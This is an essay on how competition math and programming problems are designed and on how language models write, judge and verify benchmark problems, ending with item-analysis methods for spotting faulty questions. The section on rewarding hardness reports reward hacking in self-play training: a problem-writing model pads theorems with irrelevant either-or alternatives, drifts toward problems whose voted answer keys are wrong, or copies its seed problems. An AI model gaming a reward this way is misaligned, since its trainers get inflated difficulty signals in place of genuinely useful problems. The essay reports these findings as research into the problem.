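A problem from 1983 shows what he wanted. In how many ways can you write a whole number n as a sum of powers of 2, if you may use each power at most three times? For n = 5 there are three ways: 4 + 1, 2 + 2 + 1 and 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. The idea is to write each power's count, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, as 2b + c, where b and c are 0 or 1. The b's are the binary digits of a number k and the c's are those of a number m, so n = 2k + m. Any whole number k from 0 to n/2 works and determines m, so the number of ways is n/2 + 1, with n/2 rounded down.

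Limited time is one reason to build a problem around a single idea. Students in the Putnam Competition have an average of 30 minutes per problem (Kedlaya, Savitt and Walden, 2017, *A Conversation About the Putnam Competition*). Kiran Kedlaya, who has graded the exam, says that finding the key idea usually makes the difference between a score of 0 to 2 and a score of 8 to 10. But the organisers discourage graders from giving 3 to 7 points, so this gap doesn't prove that the problems have only one idea.

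Programming contests have similar rules about wording. Burton and Hiron, in *Creating Informatics Olympiad Tasks*, want a short statement so that contestants spend their effort solving the problem rather than understanding it. DMOJ's *Contest Creation Guide*, for people who run contests on that site, advises against using too many words to make a problem seem difficult.

Reznick puts clarity ahead of brevity when the two conflict, even if the wording becomes less simple. Clear problem statements are hard to write. The contest site Codeforces requires authors to have a high contest rating or to have written a round before, yet KAN, one of its coordinators, says that in many rounds a coordinator or tester rewrites half of the statements.

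### Standard methods and lucky guesses

Setters try to choose problems that a standard method won't solve. Sammarize, who has written four Codeforces rounds, argues that a good problem needs an idea, and that any standard recipe for inventing problems would produce only "complicated algorithmic exercises". Burton and Hiron accept tasks that can be transformed into a well-known one, as long as the contestant has to find the transformation.

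A weaker version of the rule allows a standard method if it is much slower than the intended one. Another Putnam problem from 1983 is to find the distance between the tips of a clock's hands, which have lengths 3 and 4, when that distance is growing fastest.

A student who knows calculus can let θ be the angle between the hands and write the distance as D = √(25 − 24 cos θ). The angle changes at a constant rate, so the student needs the value of θ at which D grows fastest. Differentiating twice leads to

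12 cos²θ − 25 cos θ + 12 = 0,

which gives cos θ = 3/4 and D = √7. The shorter way is to imagine turning with the minute hand, so that only the hour hand moves. Its tip goes round a circle at a constant speed. It moves away from the other tip fastest when it is heading directly away from it, and at that moment the line between the tips makes a right angle with the hour hand. By Pythagoras' theorem, D² = 4² − 3² = 7.

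Reznick estimates that a reasonably competent student could finish the calculation in half an hour. He solved it the long way and saw the shortcut only when he looked at the answer. A student who misses the idea can still get full marks but has less time for the other problems. The same issue arises in olympiad geometry when a contestant can replace a clever construction with coordinates and algebra.

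Setters also want to prevent lucky guesses. Reznick avoids answers such as 0, 1, π and √2. He also avoids problems whose answer is easy to guess but hard to prove, and prefers the reverse.

Setters disagree more about problems that lead contestants towards a wrong guess. One setter's favourites include a 1984 problem that starts with an equilateral triangle of side 1. Dividing each side into thirds and cutting off the corners leaves a hexagon. The process is repeated on the hexagon, then on the 12-sided figure, and so on forever. Contestants must find the area that remains.

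The first round removes three corners, each with 1/9 of the triangle's area, for a total of 1/3. In every later round there are twice as many corners, each 1/9 as large as the corners in the round before, so each round removes 2/9 as much as the last. The total removed is

(1/3) / (1 − 2/9) = 3/7

of the triangle, which leaves 4/7 of it, or √3/7 ≈ 0.247. Most contestants who attempted the problem assumed that the shape was turning into the triangle's inscribed circle. That would give π/12 ≈ 0.262, which is about 6% too large.

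The trap is fair because the statement asked for the area as a fraction times the square root of a whole number, which rules out an answer containing π. Still, Reznick quotes another comment from the setters' discussions in which the "trouble" with a proposed problem is that the intuitive guess is wrong.

### What contestants should need to know

Reznick wanted to test mathematical maturity, not knowledge of facts. In Kedlaya and colleagues' conversation, David Savitt says that a problem may require knowing what a group is (a basic object in algebra) but not specialised results about groups. The shortlist committee for the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) removed every problem that relied on Kőnig's and Hall's theorems, which are about matching up pairs of objects, because students who hadn't met the theorems would be at a disadvantage.

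Setters apply this rule less strictly to the hardest problems. Reznick and his colleagues used the trace of a matrix, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, in the last problem of a 1985 session. They reasoned that anyone who had never heard of a trace probably couldn't solve the problem anyway.

In the Mathematical Association of America's *A life in search of problems* (2022), all four of the association's problem editors agree that the best problems have at least one solution that needs little theory, even if they also have a very technical one.

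A problem that needs no theory can still favour contestants who have seen its method before. In *How I Write Math Contest Problems*, trangium, who organises a university tournament, gives a bad example that asks for the number of paths from the lower-left to the upper-right cell of a 6 by 6 grid, moving only up or right. Every path has five moves up and five to the right, so the answer is the number of ways to choose which five of the ten moves go up, 252. trangium objects that this is routine for trained contestants, while others are unlikely to discover the trick during a contest. The domino problem with ten columns has the same weakness, since many contestants learn its recurrence in training.

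A new problem avoids this weakness, but setters have trouble telling whether a problem is new. Reznick recalls that his committee rejected a question about the best angle for firing a projectile up a hill because it sounded familiar, although nobody could name a source. According to Kedlaya and colleagues, Byron Walden worried that a 2017 problem was already known and searched journals for it. The problem turned out to have appeared in the Indian Olympiad.

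Originality isn't enough either. Reznick remarks that it would be easy to fill an exam with twelve problems that are original, convoluted and uninteresting.

### Making a programming task harder

Burton and Hiron led the Australian and French teams at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. They list several ways to make a task harder, not all of which make it deeper.

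| Change to the task | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|
| Describe the coordinates x and y as time and brightness | Obscurity |
| Ask for the whole shortest route instead of its length | Often bulk, because the program is longer |
| Change the data between questions and ask again | Bulk, or a new idea if recalculating is too slow |
| Reduce the memory limit | Tighter programming, or a new method |
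| Add a property that breaks the usual method | Often a new idea |

*Speed Limits*, a task from the 2002 Baltic Olympiad, illustrates the last row. The contestant has to find the fastest route through a road network, which is normally done with a standard method called Dijkstra's algorithm. But only some roads have a sign that changes the car's speed, so the time a road takes can depend on how the car got there. The solution is to treat each combination of intersection and speed as a separate point. A map with 100 intersections and 10 possible speeds then becomes a network of 1,000 points, and Dijkstra's algorithm works on that network.

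The first row conflicts with Burton and Hiron's own advice that statements should be easy to understand, unless the contest is meant to test finding the hidden structure. They value that skill and like tasks where it isn't obvious which branch of algorithms applies. They also ask for a solution of at most a few hundred lines, which limits how much bulk a setter can add.

The Putnam and the IOI differ on partial credit. Reznick considers it undesirable. Burton and Hiron want each task to have several solutions of different efficiency, so that weaker students can earn some points with a simple, slow program. They also like solutions that combine two algorithms. The difference over partial credit partly reflects how the contests mark answers. A computer can run a slow program on small tests and award points automatically, whereas a person has to read every incomplete proof.

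### How panels check difficulty

According to the IMO, participating countries propose problems, a committee appointed by the host prepares a shortlist, and a jury chooses the final six. For the Putnam, a committee of three writes the problems, and a fourth person helps manage the work. Kedlaya and colleagues report that the committee members solve each other's problems, rate each one for difficulty and enjoyment, and then meet to agree on the exam. Savitt says it is hard for authors to judge their own problems.

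In Reznick's time, each setter first circulated about a dozen problems without solutions, and shared the solutions only after the others had time to try the problems. The committee didn't accept a problem until it had seen a full written solution. Every exam Reznick worked on included at least one problem he couldn't solve at first sight.

Burton and Hiron recommend that setters who take a task from research give it to other people to solve, because it can look easier to the setter than it is. The setter may have spent months on the ideas behind it, and readers of a published paper can rarely tell how hard its algorithm was to find. nik_exists, who wrote a Codeforces round, moved a problem from fifth place to sixth because testers found it too hard for fifth.

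Panels still misjudge difficulty. Savitt was surprised when no contestant solved a final problem he wrote. In 2017, Walden wrote the fifth problem of a session and couldn't solve the sixth, so he thought the order was right. Others at the grading meeting disagreed. Difficulty depends partly on background, and the Putnam can't show its problems to many testers without risking a leak. These individual cases don't establish how often panels are wrong.

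The Putnam seems to be harder for most entrants than its setters would like. Reznick wanted the first problem of each session to need only a small insight, so that ordinary contestants could solve something. But Galvin reports that the median score is typically 1 out of 120. A solved problem earns at least 8 points, so in a typical year at least half of the entrants don't solve any problems.

One of Reznick's rules is that a problem only one or two contestants solve is a failure, however beautiful it is. The IOI 2024 criteria likewise require that contestants be able to solve each task during the round. A competition has to rank this year's entrants, and a problem that everyone fails contributes nothing to the ranking. AI benchmark builders receive advice that is almost the opposite of Reznick's rule. They may want problems too hard for today's models so that the benchmark lasts longer, but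 then they need other evidence that the problems are sound.

### Language models as test-solvers

Setters can now ask a language model to try a problem before a contest. In *FAIR*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 people involved in competitive programming, recruited between May and August 2025. Seven were problem-setters, all current or former contestants.

The setters described six stages of work: finding an idea, drafting the statement, proving and coding the solution, building the tests and checker, writing solutions in other languages, and outside testing. Most let models help with routine parts, such as generating random tests, translating solutions between programming languages, or polishing the wording. One still wrote all the core code by hand.

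Several also had a model attempt the problem, most often when it was an easy one, to see whether the model could solve it at once. Three of the seven would replace an easy or teaching problem if the model did. Two others thought that preventing cheating was the platform's job and shouldn't determine which problems they set.

One setter tested the hard problems too, because contestants watch a live scoreboard to decide what to try next. If somebody uses a model to solve the hardest problem early, others may conclude that it is easy and waste their time on it.

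Another setter was a judge at an offline final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where a company entered an unreleased model as a team. To protect the scoreboard, the organisers agreed that for two hours the model could attempt only problems that people had already solved. It solved one of the 13 problems. Models have improved so much since then that a setter who dropped every problem a leading model could solve would have few left.

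If setters dropped the problems a model solves, faulty problems would make up a larger share of the rest, as happens in a benchmark, so a model's failure is a reason to check the problem again. A model's success is more informative, especially if its solution is shorter than the setter's or uses a different method.

All seven setters refused to let models supply ideas because they felt it would undermine the originality and craft of their work. This is evidence of what setters value, but it doesn't show that the models' ideas were bad. Experts could judge that by grading model-written problems without knowing their source.

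Human setters also use mechanical methods. Burton and Hiron describe one in which the setter lists 30 old problems of one type, notes the features in which they differ, and chooses a combination of features that nobody has used. This quickly produces many new tasks, but Burton and Hiron find that they aren't truly original.

Reznick wrote a problem by "switching", a technique his father recommended in a book on joke-writing, which means putting an old joke into a new setting. He started with a theorem that there is a number α for which α³, α⁹, α²⁷ and so on, each rounded down, are all prime. He asked instead for a number whose successive powers, rounded down, alternate between odd and even.

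The proof narrows down α, starting with the numbers from 3 to 4, whose whole-number part is odd. Their squares run from 9 to 16, and the proof keeps only the numbers whose squares lie between 10 and 11. The cubes of these numbers cover a range more than three units long, so it includes a whole unit that starts with an odd number. The same argument works for every later power, and the shrinking intervals close in on a suitable α. Fewer contestants solved this problem than the committee had hoped, so switching can produce a hard problem as well as a trivial variation.

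### Problems that programs proposed

Competitions have also accepted a few problems that programs found. *Proposing and Solving Olympiad Geometry with Guided Tree Search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, a program that searches for theorems in plane geometry. The program found 6.7 billion theorems whose proofs need an auxiliary construction, meaning an extra point or line that the statement doesn't mention. Its developers proposed ten theorems to olympiads, and competitions in China and the United States used three. *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (2024) reports that a major city's 2024 olympiad used a problem from AIPS, a program that generates and proves algebraic inequalities.

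Three out of ten is a respectable rate, given that Savitt expected the Putnam committee to use about half of what he wrote. But the ten came from a collection of billions, so the rate is weak evidence about a typical theorem in it. Requiring an auxiliary construction is a useful filter because a program can check for one, and because it rules out theorems that follow directly from the given figure. It doesn't distinguish a surprising extra point from the first one any trained contestant would draw.

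### Which rules suit tests of machines

The rules that keep a problem correct are the same no matter who or what is solving it. Before accepting a problem, a benchmark builder should have a complete solution, as the Putnam committee does, and an independent attempt by someone who hasn't seen that solution. Codeforces also requires a validator, a program that checks that the test data meet the constraints in the problem statement.

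A problem translated into formal language still needs a solution. Before the 2024 IMO, the chair of its selection committee translated all the shortlisted problems except those in geometry into the proof language Lean. The chair's guide, *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, warns that such statements carry a high risk of mistakes if nobody has written a formal solution for them.

Rules that save contestants' time need rethinking when the test is for a model. The clock problem works in an exam because contestants can't easily spare half an hour for calculus, but a model can do that calculus in seconds, so a correct answer of √7 doesn't show that it found the idea. To test for the idea, a builder needs a problem that no standard method can solve with the model's time and tools. This is a stricter condition than a human contest needs. Short statements and solutions are still worth having because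 people have to check them.

The limits on background knowledge protect students who haven't taken a particular course. Most models have been trained on text about Hall's theorem, so it is fair to give them a problem that depends on it, but the problem may test only whether they can recognise where the theorem applies. Originality matters more when testing models than students, because a model's training data may include the Indian Olympiad problem that the Putnam committee missed. Guessable answers are also a bigger weakness in a benchmark that checks only the final answer than in the Putnam, where graders read the whole argument and would give a student little credit for a lucky guess.

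Other rules are about enjoyment. Reznick looks for simplicity, surprise and inevitability. By inevitability he means that you feel you must solve the problem and that, once you have, you can't look at it without seeing the solution. He wants students to leave the exam eager to share the problems with their friends. A model doesn't need this encouragement, and a dull problem can measure its ability well.

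Reznick doubts that the exam measures everything that matters in mathematics, even when people take it. Contestants know in advance that a solution exists, that it is probably short and clever, and that it requires little knowledge. Researchers usually know none of this, and their insights often come only after long thought about a complicated subject. Even a benchmark of flawless competition problems would therefore test only part of what a mathematician does.

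## What language models write when asked for hard problems

All the problem-setters whom Pan and colleagues interviewed refused to take ideas from language models. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the quality of such ideas by having top competitive programmers grade model-written problems.

### New problems from old ones

Eight expert setters told the researchers that they often start from a particular old problem and add, remove or change its conditions. Zhou and colleagues had a language model work the same way. They gave it a random Codeforces problem, rated easy to medium-hard, as the seed, and the model wrote a new statement, a fast solution and a brute-force solution. The brute-force solution tries every possibility, so it is slow but hard to get wrong.

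The system then runs both programs on a large set of tests that covers the small cases thoroughly. It accepts the problem only if the two agree on every test that the slow program can finish. For the domino problem, the fast program would use the recurrence and the slow one would try every arrangement. If the fast program mistakenly used F(n) for a board of width n, the two would disagree at width 2, where F(2) is 1 but there are two tilings.

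This check removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct fast solution from 86% to 94%. Out of every 100 problems, it removed about 10 with wrong solutions and left about 4. It also removed about 17 with correct solutions, perhaps because the brute-force program was wrong. The remaining wrong solutions matter more than the lost sound problems when a model can write replacements. If a builder kept only the problems that models fail, and models solved 90% of the sound ones, the share with wrong solutions would rise from 6% to 39%.

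The experts rated each problem's quality from 1 to 5. A 3 could go to a clear, solvable problem that was derivative, relied on obscure knowledge, or was hard without being elegant. A problem needed at least one clever idea to get a 4 and had to be fit for a competition to get a 5. The experts considered 61.6% of the problems good enough for training language models. Only 3.2% got the top overall grade, which also required novelty and meant that the problem could appear in a contest such as the International Olympiad in Informatics.

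Zhou and colleagues found that the models mostly combined known algorithms and tricks, or put them into familiar settings. The resulting problems tended to require specific knowledge or complicated programming, and less often a subtle observation. Complicated programming mostly adds work, and requiring specific knowledge tests whether solvers have seen a method before, not whether they can find one.

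### Two examples

In one of the top-graded problems, the contestant gets a grid of 0s and 1s and the dimensions of a rectangle. The contestant chooses where to place the rectangle, then flips whole rows or columns inside it, turning 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s. The goal is to make a "portal", with 0s inside and 1s along the edges (the corners can be either), in as few flips as possible.

The key is to look at two-by-two blocks of cells. Flipping a row or column changes either two cells of a block or none, so a block with an odd number of 1s keeps an odd number. In a finished portal, every block except the four in the corners has an even number of 1s, so a rectangle with an odd block outside the corners cannot become a portal. Trained contestants know this kind of argument, but it is a real idea, and it settles most rectangles without any search.

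The problem's worked example, a 6 by 6 grid, has the wrong printed answer, 5 flips. All six possible positions of the rectangle contain an odd block away from the corners, so no position works and the right answer is −1, the problem's code for "impossible".

The other example is one of the 4.2% of problems that were solvable but that the model couldn't solve itself. Two rival restaurant chains are opening branches at the junctions of a road network with no loops. In the seed problem, rival restaurants can't occupy neighbouring junctions. The model added a rule that restaurants of the same chain can't be exactly two roads apart, and asked for the largest possible number of restaurants. This changes more than the story, because the method that solves the seed problem no longer works.

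Its first worked example has five junctions in a line and gives the maximum as three restaurants. But four are possible without breaking either rule if chain A takes the first two junctions, chain B takes the last two and the middle one stays empty.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models struggle to write flawless examples. A human setter could correct both errors in a few minutes without changing the ideas behind the problems. As printed, though, a solver who understood the rules could conclude from the examples that they had misread them. Any failure on the restaurant problem could be due to the error in its example rather than the new rule.

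### Models as judges of quality

A builder could try to find the best few per cent of problems by having a model grade them. Zhou and colleagues found that grades from OpenAI's o3 barely correlated with those of the human experts, at 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty. The experts' quality ratings correlated with each other at 0.71, so their ratings reflected more than personal taste. The ratings by o3 and GPT-4o correlated at 0.72, so a builder who used both models might mistake their agreement for confirmation that the grades were right.

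Models can misjudge difficulty too. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, GPT-4o assessed 385 problems that the programming site LeetCode rates Hard, and labelled 321 of them Easy. It also labelled 384 of the 385 Hard problems it had written Medium. The comparison with LeetCode's ratings was somewhat unfair, because the researchers had removed numerical details such as the maximum input size, which often determine whether a simple method is fast enough.

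### Exam questions that look human

People may not notice that machine-written problems differ from human ones, even when they are looking for a difference. For *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected exam and homework questions from undergraduate game theory courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others. Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrote all of them in the same style and solved them. Sixty-seven students who knew game theory, 35 of them doctoral students in economics, then each classified 40 problems as human-written or machine-written, earning 50 cents for each correct answer.

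They were right 50.9% of the time on average. Individual scores ranged from 30% to 70%, about what you would expect if all 67 had guessed at random.

Together, however, their 2,680 judgements were slightly more accurate than chance. Golub and colleagues kept the students' answers as they were and repeatedly shuffled the true labels, "human" and "machine", among the problems. Only 1.4% of the shuffles matched the answers as well as the true labels did, though many should have if the students had noticed nothing.

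Only students who could see the solutions showed any sign of being able to tell the two kinds of problem apart. When these students had medium or high confidence, they were right 53.4% of the time.

The clearest measurable difference was the ratio of words in the solution to words in the statement.

| Source | Words in statement | Words in solution | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructors | 149 | 293 | 2.27 |
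| GPT-5, short prompt | 165 | 312 | 1.96 |
| GPT-5, long prompt | 188 | 299 | 1.66 |

Golub and colleagues infer that instructors write problems that need more reasoning per unit of set-up. But the solutions were all about the same length, so most of the difference between the instructors' problems and GPT-5's comes from GPT-5's longer statements. Word counts also don't show whether a solution contains an idea or a page of algebra. The result does suggest that GPT-5 departed from the competition norm of short statements.

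The prompts asked for original exam questions but didn't ask for especially hard ones. The long prompt also told GPT-5 to fool an expert. Golub and colleagues point out that being different doesn't make the questions worse, and that a better prompt could probably remove this particular clue.

### Valid but easier

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares human-written and machine-written questions by how well models answer them. It uses two reading comprehension tests written by people. The questions in DROP require counting, comparing and arithmetic based on a passage. Those in CondaQA are about the implications of a negative statement, and each is paired with several slightly different versions of the passage. A model that understands the negation should answer correctly for every version.

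The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and new versions of the passages. The instructions written for human workers gave poor results, so they broke the job into steps and added filters. With these changes, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions met the original guidelines. Sixteen language researchers then compared the human and machine work without being told which was which, and often preferred the machine's.

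To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. The CondaQA columns show how often a model got all versions of a question right, and the DROP columns show how closely its answers matched the answer key.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, machine | DROP, human | DROP, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
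| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The machine-written version of DROP was much easier than the human-written one for all five models. The machine-written version of CondaQA was easier for three of them, but Llama ranked first on the human version and last on the machine version. A builder who wanted only to rank the models would therefore have ranked them differently using the machine-written CondaQA.

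Gill and colleagues suggest that people interpret guidelines loosely and add flourishes, which makes their questions more varied and harder to answer. The step-by-step prompts may also have made the machine's questions valid but simple.

Some of the gap may have causes other than who wrote the questions. DROP's original writers had to produce questions that an earlier AI system couldn't answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. The human questions may also contain more faults. In the blind comparison, the language researchers judged 58% of the human CondaQA questions valid, compared with 65% of the machine's. Some of the "lost" difficulty could therefore be artificial hardness, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

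### Asking for a particular difficulty

Models that write easy questions by default may not write harder ones when asked. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini for questions at specified levels of difficulty and measured the actual difficulty by how often 21 models got them wrong. The correlation between requested and actual difficulty was 0.12 in mathematics, 0.06 in common-sense reasoning and 0.04 in language understanding. For the language questions, having the model rate the difficulty afterwards raised the correlation only to 0.09.

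It rose to 0.42 when the model attempted each question several times and the researchers counted how often its answers disagreed with the answer key. A model's attempts at a problem may show how hard it is better than the model's predictions do. But this measure has the usual weakness that a wrong key also causes disagreement.

The researchers' own system, BenchMaker, adds several remedies one after another, so we can see how much each contributes. This table shows some of the stages for mathematics. An AI judge scored the answer keys on a scale where MATH, a human-written benchmark, gets 1.

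| Stage | Correctness of keys | Error rate on hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for varied questions | 0.660 | 54.8% |
| Check each step while writing | 0.928 | 48.1% |
| Settle conflicts between key and solver | 0.987 | 43.4% |
| Show the model its hardest questions and ask for harder ones | 0.971 | 60.1% |
| All methods together | 0.922 | 65.0% |
| MATH, written by people | 1.000 | 65.2% |

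Correcting the answer keys lowered the error rate from 54.8% to 43.4%, so about a fifth of the apparent difficulty disappeared. Checking each step may also have changed the questions, but settling conflicts changes only the key and its explanation, and this alone lowered the error rate by nearly five points.

The later stages made the hardest questions about as difficult as those in MATH. The answer keys became slightly less accurate again, but the error rate rose by more than 20 points, so wrong keys probably explain only part of that rise. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found three with wrong answers and three that were confusing. The system can therefore produce questions that models fail and whose keys are mostly right, but it is unclear whether models fail because the ideas are hard or because the calculations are long, since one of the system's strategies for raising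 difficulty is to require more reasoning steps.

This kind of complexity can cause faults. *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (2026) describes a physics problem generator whose problems got high marks from human raters for hardness and complex language, but somewhat lower marks for being solvable. The system starts from valid equations, but when the language model turns a complicated one into a story, it sometimes leaves out a variable, which can make the problem impossible to solve.

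*Ask-E* (2026) tests whether a model can hit a target difficulty. The model talks to a weaker and a stronger solver, then writes a question. The model succeeds if exactly one solver answers correctly. This rules out questions that are too easy and questions that nobody can answer, such as guessing a number between one and a million. A single question could still separate the solvers by luck, or because it requires an obscure fact that only one of them can recall.

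### What happens when hardness is rewarded

A generator that is rewarded thousands of times in a training loop for writing hard problems can learn whatever trick gets the reward. Bailey and colleagues studied this in the proof language Lean, starting with 3,323 theorems and aiming to prove as many as possible.

Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives three roles to copies of one small model. In each round, the Conjecturer takes a theorem that nobody has proved yet in the run and writes a simpler, related one as a stepping stone. The Solver makes eight attempts to prove each theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The Guide judges whether the new theorem is relevant and cleanly stated. The Conjecturer's reward is

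R = R_solve × R_guide.

The first factor, R_solve, is the usual 1 − s, where s is the Solver's success rate, with nothing for theorems that it never proves or that are among the easiest 30% in their batch. The second factor is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance ranges from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion ranges from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. R_guide can't fall below zero, and it is zero if complexity is 3 or 4.

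Suppose the Solver proves a clean theorem in two of its eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. If the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 4.5. A second theorem ends in a tangle of unrelated alternatives, and the Solver proves it once in eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.875. The Guide gives it 4 for complexity, so its reward is 0. Without the Guide, the second theorem would get a higher reward than the first.

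When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer's theorems became more convoluted. The share ending in an either-or conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with below 10% among the original theorems, and conclusions grew to almost ten times the original length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the original levels.

"Or" is probably so useful to the Conjecturer because it makes a theorem harder without adding any new mathematics. For any whole number n, n² + n is even, so it is also true that n² + n is even, or n is prime, or 7 divides n + 3. Adding alternatives never makes a true theorem false, so it can't make the theorem impossible to prove. But the Solver now has to work out which alternative to prove and may waste attempts on the others.

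The tangled theorems were also less useful for training. Without the Guide, the Solver received far more theorems of usable difficulty but proved fewer of the original theorems. Bailey and colleagues extrapolate the curves to estimate that it would eventually prove 65.5% of the originals, compared with 67.1% with the Guide. This 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainty of about 1.1 points in such estimates, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run.

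Even without the Guide, rewarding difficulty worked better than leaving the Conjecturer untrained, and much better than training the Solver on the original theorems alone. A training set can contain many ugly problems as long as some of them help, but in a benchmark each of those problems counts towards the score.

Rewarding something other than difficulty can lead to a different shortcut. *CompassPlay* rewards a new theorem if learning from its proof would change the Solver in the same direction as learning from the proof of the seed theorem. The easiest way to earn this reward is to repeat the seed, and after 75 rounds 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a plain difficulty reward, the rate was below 1%. *CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*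 (2026) also multiplies several factors, for validity, correctness and structure, so that the generator can't earn much just by making its problems bigger.

### When solvers vote on the answer key

*R-Zero* (2025) trains two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. This key can be wrong, whereas Lean accepts only correct proofs, however ugly the theorem. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers disagree, because disagreement suggests that the problem is at the edge of the Solver's ability.

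But a majority vote is also least reliable when the answers are split. Suppose the Solver makes nine attempts and all its wrong answers are the same. If each attempt is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. At 60% per attempt, the majority is right 73% of the time, and at 50%, only half the time. The Challenger's reward therefore pushes it towards problems whose keys are likely to be wrong.

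According to VentureBeat, the share of correct answer keys, judged against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, in VisPlay, a system that writes questions about images.

In one version of R-Zero, the Solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks still rose by 6.49 points after three rounds, so training can work even when many answer keys are wrong. A benchmark needs more accurate keys. If the third round's problems were used as a test, a perfect solver would score about 63%, and a model that made exactly the same mistakes as the voters would score 100%.

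### Evidence that harder problems can be better

Some of these studies also support asking for harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty and its gain in difficulty over the seed both correlated with experts' quality ratings, at up to 0.60. On average, the new problems were rated 334 points harder than their seeds on the Codeforces scale. A contestant with an even chance of solving the seed would have about a 13% chance of solving a problem that much harder. Problems that experts considered novel gained 498 points, while the others gained 108.

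This is good evidence that difficulty and quality can rise together, but it has two limitations. First, the quality ratings depended partly on difficulty, since a trivial solution could lower a problem's rating and a 5 required an appropriate challenge. Second, the model had not been trained to maximise difficulty. Without the Guide, Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer learned to raise difficulty alone, so the correlation may not hold after such training.

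Builders also need experts to rate difficulty. When a language model predicted the difficulty instead, the correlation with quality fell to about 0.18. That is better than the 0.07 from asking a model about quality directly, but too weak to pick out the best problems reliably.

The Guide also counts in the models' favour, because it is a language model and it prevented the collapse. But its task was much narrower than judging quality. Bailey and colleagues had watched a long trial run, noted what was wrong with the theorems and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. The final instructions name either-or conclusions. A model can evidently apply a rule like this thousands of times, but people had to notice the problem first. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest theorems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the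 Solver improves.

The strongest results for model-written problems come from the mathematics agents of Guo and colleagues. Human raters checked 127 of the new problems that GPT-5.2 had accepted as valid and agreed that 126 were valid. They also rated 35 problems based on IMO and CMO olympiad questions and found that the standard solution template no longer worked for 34 of them. Across a larger set, the human raters' difficulty scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-5.2's.

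That agreement is far better than o3's in Zhou and colleagues' study, perhaps because GPT-5.2 is a newer model, but also because it had an easier task. It compared each problem with its seed on a defined scale, whereas o3 had to judge overall quality. The checkers also saw only problems that had passed the system's own filters. Their ratings show that the system can produce sound problems that are harder than their seeds, but not whether competition organizers would want them.

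## Finding suspect problems from patterns of right and wrong answers

A builder can look for faulty problems without reading them, using a table with a row for each solver, a column for each problem, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Unlike a pass rate, the table shows whether strong solvers did better on a problem than weak ones.

### Six solvers and three problems

Suppose six solvers take a test of 20 problems. Three of the problems have the same pass rate, 50%.

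| Solver | Total score | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Testers call a question an item, and the correlation between an item's column and the total scores is its item-total correlation. For a problem with pass rate p, it equals

r = (M₁ − M) / s × √(p / (1 − p)),

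where M₁ is the average total of the solvers who passed the problem, M is the average total of all solvers, and s is the standard deviation of the totals. Here M is 10.5, s is about 5.12, and the square root is 1.

The solvers who passed Problem 1 average 15, so its correlation is 4.5/5.12, or 0.88. Those who passed Problem 2 average 11, which gives 0.10, and those who passed Problem 3 average 6, which gives −0.88.

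Problem 1 shows the pattern expected of a sound problem. The pattern of right and wrong answers to Problem 2 looks random, so its statement may be ambiguous. Problem 3 may have a wrong answer key, like the ten-column domino board with a key of 55.

Very hard problems can't reach a high correlation, however sound they are. A problem that only solver A passed would have a correlation of 0.65. With 100 solvers whose totals are evenly spaced, a problem that only the best one solves has a correlation of 0.17. A builder who discards everything below 0.2 would therefore throw away the hardest sound problems. Comparing each correlation with the highest value possible at that pass rate is safer.

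### The audit of nine benchmarks

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of reporting a model's average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model, all the questions must depend on a single ability, and models with more of it must be more likely to answer each question correctly. Models' results on any two questions should then not be negatively correlated, except by chance. A question that correlates negatively with many others violates this assumption and is worth checking.

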